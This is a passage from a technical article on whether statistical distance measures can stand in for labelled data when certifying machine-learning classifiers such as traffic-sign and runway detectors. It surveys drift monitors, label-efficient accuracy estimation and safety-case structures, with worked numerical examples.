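Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, replaced the yes-or-no decision with a score from 0 to 1. They also replaced the earlier power analysis with one that doesn't assume how the data are distributed. The new analysis repeatedly draws correctly and incorrectly classified samples to find the batch size at which the test accepts the first kind and rejects the second. For the driving data, this gave a batch size of 140 samples instead of 120.

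To build the score, researchers added artificial fog and frost to pictures of traffic signs and assembled batches in which the classifier got anywhere from none to all of the pictures wrong. They measured each batch's distance from the training data and fitted a curve from distance to error rate. During operation, the curve gives an expected error rate for a new batch based on its distance. Engineers could then set a stricter limit on that rate near a school than on a motorway.

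The score covers the accuracies that the 2022 test left out, but it is still 1 minus an estimated accuracy. It therefore depends on the link premise, and the curve has to hold for kinds of damage that the engineers did not simulate. With fog and frost, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov score correctly rejected 11 batches and missed one bad batch. With motion blur and defocus, which were not used to fit the curve, it rejected 13 batches, five of them wrongly, and missed no bad ones. That result is promising, but it comes from very few bad batches.

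The researchers also compared the score with the older thresholds, counting batches below 60% accuracy as bad. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov score rejected 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15 bad ones. The older threshold for the same distance, even after retuning, rejected nothing and missed 104. Most of the other older thresholds also missed about 100, which would be expected if the distance for a partly wrong batch is only part of the way to the threshold. The untuned Wasserstein threshold missed none but wrongly rejected 353 batches. The exact figures may be unreliable, because correct rejections and misses should add up to the same number of bad batches for every distance, but the totals range from 104 to 164.

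### A Bayesian network for a convoy

A distance can also be one input among several. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, the convoy system described earlier feeds SafeML's output into a *Bayesian network*, a model that connects uncertain quantities through conditional probabilities. The network assigns probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the "critical ML failure" state, the vehicle stops relying on the sign classifier and switches to a simpler form of adaptive cruise control.

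SafeML compares the pixel values of each image with those of the training images for the predicted sign, separately for red, green and blue. It treats the image as reliable if all three p-values exceed 0.01, so a deviation in one colour is enough to raise an alarm. (One sentence in the paper reverses this rule, but the formula and the results match the version given here.) If the p-values are valid, up to 3% of normal images will cause a false alarm.

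The p-values may well be invalid for single images. A training set mixes bright and dark pictures, while one photograph usually has one kind of lighting, so its pixels are not independent draws from the mixture. An ordinary dark photograph could get a p-value near zero even if the classifier labels it correctly.

Without SafeML, the network gave "fully safe" the highest probability, 42%, in two of three cases with a misread sign. With SafeML, eight of the ten results included an alarm. The classifier had misread the sign in six of these and read it correctly in two. "Critical ML failure" was the most probable state in all eight, at 54% when the vehicle was travelling at 40 km/h and 42% at 90 km/h. The alarm therefore changed the outcome even when speed and distance looked normal, as the designers intended.

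But the 54% comes from the probabilities built into the network, so it is the same whether or not the classifier misread the sign, and it does not measure how often an alarm is right. The table cannot provide a false-alarm rate either, because the researchers deliberately concentrated on misclassified images. They call the false alarms non-disruptive and acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses unreliable predictions. The experiment shows that an alarm selects the fallback, but it would take driving tests to show whether the convoy then avoids a collision.

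### When a test finds no difference

The convoy system treats a p-value above 0.01 as a sign that the image is reliable. But a large p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, which may be because there were too few data. With 15 independent pictures, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant at the 1% level, so a real distance of 0.2 will nearly always go undetected. A manufacturer that treats "no significant difference" as "same conditions" is therefore more likely to get the result it wants if it collects less data. With a million pictures, by contrast, a distance of 0.002 is significant even if it has no practical effect.

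An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The engineers first choose δ, the largest distance they consider acceptable. The test assumes that the true distance is at least δ, and the engineers conclude that the conditions are equivalent only if the data rule that assumption out. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the computed distance plus its margin of error must be below δ.

A small sample rightly makes it harder for the manufacturer to show equivalence. Suppose δ is 0.10 for some feature and the engineers know the reference distribution exactly. With 120 independent pictures, the margin of error of 0.124 calculated earlier exceeds δ, so they could not show equivalence even if the computed distance were zero. They would need about 500 pictures to pass the test more than half the time when conditions have not changed.

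The statistics do not determine the margin δ. A margin of 0.10 is useful for a safety argument only if someone can show that smaller shifts are harmless, which again requires labelled data or a justified link between distance and accuracy.

### Harmless and harmful changes

If the monitor is meant only to detect when the car has left its approved conditions, an alarm at the Austrian border is correct even if the classifier classifies Austrian signs perfectly. But an operator deciding whether to stop using the classifier needs to tell harmful changes from harmless ones, and ordinary distances are poor at this.

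In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared monitors' alarms with actual changes in accuracy on 14 real and benchmark shifts. They used two pretrained classifiers for tabular data, TabPFN and TabICL, and first converted images and text into numerical features. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. They tested existing monitors and their own, CALD, which briefly retrains the last part of the classifier to change its answers on the field data while keeping them correct on labelled reference examples. CALD raises an alarm if this retraining succeeds easily.

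The table gives averages over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on unshifted data.

| Monitor | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |
| Classifier's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

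The maximum mean discrepancy raised an alarm at nearly every shift, which is the main reason it caught nearly every harmful one. On one census dataset, it raised an alarm every time even though accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. CALD did better, but it also raised alarms on many harmless shifts. Its settings for each dataset were based partly on known shifted data, though the researchers report similar average detection with fixed settings.

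No distance-based monitor can track harm perfectly, because accuracy changes only if inputs move into or out of the region where the classifier makes mistakes, while a distance responds to movement anywhere. If the German cars start to encounter more yield signs and fewer stop signs, and the classifier classifies both perfectly, the distance grows but the accuracy stays the same.

CALD derives from Detectron, a test that Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan designed for unlabeled field data in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). Like Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Detectron trains critics to disagree with the classifier on the field data. It raises an alarm if they disagree more often than similar critics do on fresh reference data.

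One of the tests used microscope images of lymph-node tissue, in which a classifier looks for signs that cancer has spread. Hospitals stain and photograph the tissue differently, and accuracy fell markedly on images from a new hospital. With ten new images and a 5% false-alarm rate, Detectron detected the change 97% of the time, while Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the classifier's outputs detected it 16% of the time. With 50 images, the better version of Detectron detected it every time and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests 87% of the time. On a set of newly collected photographs, another harmful shift, Detectron's detection rate at 50 images was 92%, compared with 12% for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. The study tested only harmful shifts, so it does not show how Detectron behaves when a change is harmless.

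In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tracked its performance over later half-year periods. The records changed but the model's performance hardly did, and their monitor, D3M, raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the alternatives. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell and every monitor detected the shift.

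D3M also needs no field labels, and unlike Detectron it does not need the training data during use. It samples many variants of the classifier's last layer, finds the one that disagrees with the classifier most often, and records that disagreement rate. On the tissue images it detected the change 89% of the time with ten images and 99% with 50. On a heart-disease dataset with 50 patients, its detection rate averaged 69% but varied by 33 points between runs, so a certifier would want to see more than one run.

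### Tests that use field labels

Tests without labels can detect only changes that appear in the inputs or in the classifier's response to them. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tests the error rate itself, which requires correct labels for at least some field data, though these may arrive late. The monitor calculates an upper limit for the error rate on the reference data and keeps updating a lower limit for the error rate in the field. It raises an alarm when the lower limit for the field exceeds the upper limit for the reference data by more than a chosen tolerance. If the upper limit is 3% and the tolerance is five percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm once the lower limit exceeds 8%.

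This test also solves the problem of repeated checking. An ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm rate has that rate only for a single use, and repeating it as data arrive soon raises the chance of at least one false alarm above 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits that hold simultaneously at all times, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level.

In tests, handwritten digits were blurred, overdrawn with a zigzag or moved within the picture. Only the moved digits consistently set off the alarm, although a person would probably find that change the least troublesome. When fog was added to photographs, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A distance that matched how different the pictures looked to people could easily have ranked these changes wrongly.

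If this monitor raises no alarm, that does not prove the classifier is safe. To show that the error rate remains acceptable, the operator would need an upper bound on the field error that is below the permitted level.

Because labels are expensive, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few correct labels with many unlabelled inputs. Another model labels these inputs, and the monitor estimates the error rate from the artificial labels. It then uses the correct labels to measure the bias in this estimate and subtracts that bias. The corrected estimate is right on average however poor the labelling model is, but a better model makes it more precise.

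In one experiment, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step while the researchers gradually added noise. The average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800, and a monitor without labels never did. These monitors were allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

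Part of the delay arises because the monitor measures the average error since the start. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 2% for 600 steps and then jumps to 20%. The average needs another 231 steps to pass 7%, and confirming this with statistical confidence takes still more data. Smaller increases in error generally take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related test that the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in error.

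Tests with labels are therefore too slow to trigger a handover in a moving car. They suit an operator who labels some stored pictures every week and decides whether to keep the classifier in service. A distance can be computed fast enough for the car, but someone still has to find out what an alarm means. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose reproducing the observed change on labelled data to estimate its effect. They separate changes in the population from faults in the data, which generally improved their estimates. For a sign classifier, this would mean distinguishing new roads from a dirty lens, which need different fixes.

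### What a validated monitor can support

Farhad and colleagues describe monitors such as SafeML as building blocks that "will hardly be the silver bullet", and expect a safety argument to combine them with other measures. A validated monitor can support roughly this claim: if the inputs change in one of the tested ways by at least a stated amount, the system will raise an alarm within a stated time with a stated probability, and the fallback will then keep the vehicle safe. The manufacturer would also have to state how many false alarms to expect per hour of driving under approved conditions, and test the fallback separately with real handovers.

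Such a claim helps to enforce the limits of a certificate, but it does not show that the classifier is accurate enough within those limits. The monitor will also miss some failures however well the engineers tune it. It cannot detect that the correct answer to a familiar picture has changed, as with the motorway sign. It will also miss ordinary mistakes on ordinary pictures, because there is no shift in the data.

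A distance monitor can also miss short failures. If a misread "no entry" sign is in view for one second, it takes up at most a quarter of a four-second batch and can raise a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance by no more than 0.25. The car may also have passed the sign before the batch is complete.

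## The evidence a certifier would need

A monitor only has to detect a change, but a manufacturer that wants a certifier to accept an accuracy figure inferred from a distance must show how wrong that figure could be in a country where nobody has checked the classifier's answers. It can do this by testing the estimator in other countries or by labelling some pictures from the new one, which is usually cheaper.

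Suppose a carmaker has approval for its sign classifier in Germany and wants to extend that approval to Austria. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

### Testing the estimator

The estimator is the whole procedure that turns unlabelled pictures into an accuracy, including the choice of features, the distance, the batch size and the curve from distance to accuracy. The carmaker has to fix all of these before the test, along with a plan like this one:

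| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Shifts covered | Redrawn pictograms with the same meaning, rain, dusk, a new camera of the same type |
| Shifts excluded | Signs whose meaning differs, signs that Germany does not have |
| Data for fitting the estimator | Labelled pictures from Germany and eight other countries |
| Data for testing it | Labelled pictures from 12 further countries, held by an independent laboratory |
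| Pass mark | No overstatement above 2 points in any country, or above 5 points for any safety-relevant sign |
| Expiry | Any change to the classifier, the camera software or the estimator |

The test countries have to be real ones that weren't used in the fitting, because curves fitted to artificial corruptions did badly on natural shifts. The laboratory keeps the labels so that engineers can't keep adjusting the estimator until it passes. Durand and colleagues propose a similar rule for aircraft data, under which a certification team withholds part of every new collection and returns only the results to the developers.

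The pass mark limits overstatements of accuracy because a low mean error can hide them. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, when average thresholded confidence overstated accuracy, it did so by 8.4 points on average, more than its mean error. A certifier would also want the worst case and the results for each sign, since an estimate can be right overall but badly wrong for the trucks-with-trailers sign. Approval of the estimator expires when the classifier changes, because retraining can alter the accuracy that corresponds to a given distance, as it did for the radar images.

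Even a perfect result in 12 countries is limited evidence. If those countries are like a random sample of the ones where the carmaker will use the estimator, the chance of it missing the pass mark in the next country could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper limit below 5% would take 59 countries without a failure, and the EU has only 27. The carmaker could split each country's data by region or month, but these would not be independent tests.

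*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best recent results for approval without labels, but they have the same problem. Its filter uses the classifier's outputs to estimate the chance that each answer is right. It approves the classifier only if there is convincing evidence that the average chance on the new data is no more than a chosen margin below the average on the reference data. In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images of land use, accuracy fell by more than 3 points about 8,400 times, and the filter approved none of those cases. But the experiments reuse the same 46 sets of images in different combinations, so they are closer to a few dozen independent tests than to thousands.

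Pouget and colleagues also prove less than a certifier would need. The limit on wrong approvals holds only if the estimated chances are accurate on the new data, apart from a small known error, and measuring that error requires labels. They therefore suggest collecting a small labelled sample from a prospective user and using it to correct the margin. If the margin is 3 points and the estimator overstates accuracy by 1 point in Germany and 4 points in Austria, the corrected margin is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. They add that the filter assesses average performance and does not address safety-critical uses in which individual or worst-case errors matter.

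Testing the estimator thus takes labels from 20 other countries, whereas the classifier's accuracy in Austria can be measured with labels from Austria alone. Labeling data from the other countries makes sense only if the carmaker will reuse the estimator many times or expects to need estimates where labels are unavailable.

### A few hundred Austrian labels

The carmaker records 40,400 signs at random from a year of Austrian driving, with one picture of each, and labels a random 400, which takes an afternoon. The classifier is right on 340 of them, a measured accuracy of 85% with a 95% confidence interval from 81.5% to 88.5%. If the distance curve had predicted 94%, these labels would have been enough to refute it.

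The other 40,000 pictures can still help, through *prediction-powered inference*, the correction behind Zhang and colleagues' monitor. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific data. Let Y be 1 if the classifier is right about a picture and 0 if it is wrong, and let f be a prediction of Y that needs no label. With n labelled and N unlabelled pictures, the estimated accuracy is

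(average of f over the N unlabelled pictures) − (average of f − Y over the n labelled pictures)

The subtracted term measures how much the predictions overstate accuracy. The 95% interval extends on each side by

1.96 · √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

For the carmaker, f could be a simple distance rule. It predicts a correct answer if the picture's features are close to those of some reference picture, and a wrong one otherwise. Suppose the 400 labelled pictures come out like this:

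| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference data | 332 | 20 |
| Far from the reference data | 8 | 40 |

The rule predicts 352 correct answers, or 88%, so it overstates the accuracy by 3 points. Of the 40,000 unlabelled pictures, 89% are close to the reference data. The corrected estimate is 89% − 3% = 86%. The variance is 0.069 for f − Y and 0.098 for f, which gives a margin of 2.6 points and an interval from 83.4% to 88.6%. Without the distance, the carmaker would have needed about 700 labels to get the same precision.

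The interval is valid even if the rule is poor. If the rule classed every picture as close, it would predict an accuracy of 100%. The labelled pictures would show that this was 15 points too high, and the corrected estimate would be 85%, with the same interval as from the labels alone. Poor predictions can widen the interval, though. If the rule classed pictures by coin toss, the margin would grow from 3.5 points to 6.0.

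*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a tuning weight λ, where λ = 0 ignores the predictions and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased, and that a suitable λ keeps its variance no larger than that of an estimate from labels alone.

The basic method requires that both samples be independent draws from the same distribution and that engineers developed the rule f on other data. German labels therefore can't correct predictions for Austria. Inferring accuracy from distance alone is flawed for the same reason, because it either corrects the Austrian predictions by the overstatement found elsewhere or leaves them uncorrected.

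The formula can also fail for very good classifiers. If all 400 answers were right and the rule had predicted so, both variances could be zero, and the formula would give an accuracy of exactly 100% with no margin. The ordinary exact lower limit for 400 correct answers is 99.3%. The formula relies on a normal approximation that fails when errors are this rare, so a certifier should ask for an exact limit calculated from the count or for one of the versions that Angelopoulos and colleagues provide for finite samples. The method also works for hazardous errors, if Y records those instead of correct answers.

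### Labelling unfamiliar pictures first

A random sample of 400 pictures contains only about 44 that are far from the reference data, although most errors occur on such pictures. The carmaker could deliberately label more of them and reweight the results, as in the earlier snow example. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) let the chance of labelling a picture, π, depend on the picture. They start from the prediction f for every picture and, for each labelled one, add the correction (Y − f)/π. If a picture had a 1 in 22 chance of being labelled, its correction is therefore multiplied by 22.

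Suppose 4,400 of 40,000 pictures are far from the reference data, and the carmaker labels 200 of them and 200 of the 35,600 close ones. The classifier is right on 34 of the far pictures and 188 of the close ones. The plain average is 55.5%, which is far too low because half of the sample is unfamiliar. With weights of 22 and 178, the estimate is

(34 × 22 + 188 × 178) / 40,000 = 85.5%

The margin is about 3.0 points, slightly worse than the 2.6 points from random labelling combined with the distance rule. Labelling only about 65 far pictures would have given the most precise overall figure. But the carmaker has found 178 errors instead of 60, and knows much more about which unfamiliar signs cause trouble.

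*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method for both finding a network's errors and estimating its accuracy. One version chooses pictures by the distance between the network's last-layer activations and those it produced on the training data. Across five combinations of network and dataset, DeepEST's variants found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of labels, and their accuracy estimates were about as precise. Zrnic and Candès chose what to label by the model's uncertainty, and in some experiments used over 80% fewer labels than classical methods. *DeepSample* (2024) also compares distance with confidence as a basis for choosing what to label.

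DeepEST selects about a fifth of its test inputs at random because an input can closely resemble the training data and still have a different correct label, as the motorway sign would. If familiar pictures had no chance of selection, testers could not detect that the classifier now gets them wrong, however they weighted the results.

A very small chance of being labelled also makes the estimate noisy. If the carmaker labelled only 20 of the close pictures, each would stand for 1,780, and a single error would move the estimate by about 4.5 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) traces overly noisy estimates to such extreme sampling probabilities. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) reduces the problem by learning a smooth labelling rule that minimises the variance. A misleading distance can therefore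 waste labels and widen the interval, but with proper weights and enough labels it does not bias the result, as it could if distance were used in place of labels.

### Two versions of the safety argument

A common way to write a safety case is to break a top claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses this structure for machine learning. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment.

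Suppose the carmaker's system only advises the driver, and its requirements for Austria are an accuracy of at least 80% and a hazardous error on at most 2% of signs. An argument that relies on distance alone, as in SafeML's original workflow, would look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures represent Austrian driving | 40,000 unlabelled pictures from every region and season | The recorded drives match those that the certificate would cover |
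| The Austrian pictures are close to the German ones | A computed distance of 0.06 | The pictures are independent, and the distance captures every change that matters |
| Accuracy is at least 80% (**the argument breaks here**) | A curve from distance to accuracy, fitted in other countries | The same distance costs the same accuracy in Austria, and signs keep their meaning |
| Hazardous errors affect at most 2% of signs (**and again here**) | None | Hazardous errors are a small and known share of all errors |

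The accuracy claim fails because it depends on assumptions about the correct Austrian answers, and the evidence contains none of those answers. A successful test of the estimator in 12 other countries would make those assumptions more plausible, but confidence in them would still be subject to the 22% limit calculated above. The claim about hazardous errors has no support even if the accuracy estimate is exactly right.

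The other version keeps the distance but puts it beside labelled tests and a monitor:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Signs keep their German meaning, or the system handles the exceptions | A comparison of the two countries' sign catalogues, and tests of how the car detects the country | The catalogues are complete and current |
| Accuracy is at least 80% | 400 random labels and 40,000 unlabelled pictures, with an interval starting at 83.4% | Both samples come from the driving that the certificate covers, and the labels are correct |
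| Hazardous errors affect at most 2% of signs | Three such errors in the 400, so at most about 1.9% with 95% confidence, and separate tests of the most dangerous signs | The same |
| Drivers can cope with the remaining errors | Trials with recorded sequences of signs | Drivers in the trials behave like customers |
| The operator will notice later changes | A distance monitor tested on labelled shifts, and 400 new labels every three months | A change either shows in the pictures or lasts until the next labelled sample |

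The labelled argument still works without the distance. The lower end of its accuracy interval falls from 83.4% to 81.5%, which is still above the requirement, but the operator may have to wait up to three months to notice a change. The other argument provides no evidence about accuracy without the distance.

The labelled argument should also have an expiry date. Pai points out that a runway-sign detector's miss rate may change as its inputs drift, so a requirement on that rate makes sense only over a period when the inputs are stable. Pai also wants engineers to verify the detector on real, correlated image sequences. For the carmaker, this means testing on sequences that show a car's whole approach to a sign, as well as on single pictures.

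### Two arguments from aviation

Durand and colleagues give a worked certification argument for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Under a hazard analysis of the aircraft, the network may fail in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. The certification team's withheld set has 3,488 labelled images from nine flights. None of its landings appear in the training set.

Nine flights can't demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so the estimate comes from simulated landings, where the correct answer is known. A search algorithm looks for the combinations of distance and approach angle at which the network fails and weights them by how often they are expected to occur. Durand and colleagues deliberately stopped the search early to show what happens when a system misses its target. The estimated failure rate was 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the limit. They suggest improving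 the network, checking the simulator with flight tests, or using the network only within two nautical miles of the runway.

They train the network on every runway where the aircraft is expected to land, including those at 65 airports that the company's own cargo airline serves, and call this "healthy" overfitting. This is the opposite of using statistical distance to argue that the network will work in new places. The carmaker could do the same by adding Austrian signs to the training data before asking for approval. They compare distributions only to check that the test set covers the operating conditions. During flight, a health monitor checks whether the network is confident, whether it has found the expected runway and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped.

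*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) applies existing aviation software standards to a system closer to the carmaker's. The system reads airport signs and can warn the crew or trigger braking. Two networks read each sign. They have different designs, and different people developed them on separate data. A safety monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the sign or its position. Of 23 certification objectives, the team met 14 directly and covered four more by testing the networks instead of the final code. It used the two networks and the monitor to justify the remaining five.

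The data are the weak point. The requirements specify images from three airports in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, but the images come from flight simulators, and the published table lists only 48 of them in snow. Even if all 48 were independent test images and a network classified every one correctly, the result would only show that its error rate in snow is below about 6%. The two networks could also give the same wrong answer. A distance might help detect images that neither network has learned to handle, but Dmitriev and colleagues leave such detection to future work.

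Both arguments have gaps in their evidence of real performance, which redundancy, restricted use or simulated images with known labels are meant to fill. Neither argument uses a statistical distance to estimate accuracy.

### When labels cannot arrive in time

The best argument for relying on distance is that somebody has to decide now, even when the outcomes are not available. Pouget and colleagues mention medical outcomes that nobody can observe, because they depend on a treatment the patient did not get, and reoffending, which shows up only years later. Switching the classifier off may also do harm if people depend on it. In such cases the realistic alternative to a distance is a guess, and a tested distance should be better.

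Suppose labelled tests elsewhere show that the classifier fails in 10% of new settings, and that a distance monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. If the monitor stays silent in the next setting, the probability that the classifier fails there drops from 10% to 2.7%. If it raises an alarm, the probability rises to 31%. A decision-maker should take this into account. But the 10%, 80% and 20% all come from labelled tests, and they apply only if the new setting resembles the old ones. The 2.7% can also inform a decision under uncertainty, but it is much weaker than evidence that the classifier has met a requirement.

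The case for relying on distance estimates instead of labels is weak for road signs, because once cars have recorded the signs, one person can label 400 pictures in a little over an hour, at ten seconds each. The certifier can allow a short trial in which the classifier gives the driver no advice, and decide after the pictures are labelled.

If labels really take months, the certifier can restrict use to conditions where an error does little harm, as Durand and colleagues do by limiting the distance from the runway. It can also ask for a conservative bound, such as Rosenfeld and Garg's with the corrected training from Marchant and colleagues. If signs keep their meaning, that bound may be enough for an advisory system that needs 80%, but is probably too loose for one that needs 99%. A provisional approval could combine both measures and lapse after a set date, by which the operator must supply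 labels.

If a wrong approval could kill someone and none of these measures makes the risk acceptable, the certifier should refuse the certificate until labels are available, however small the distance.
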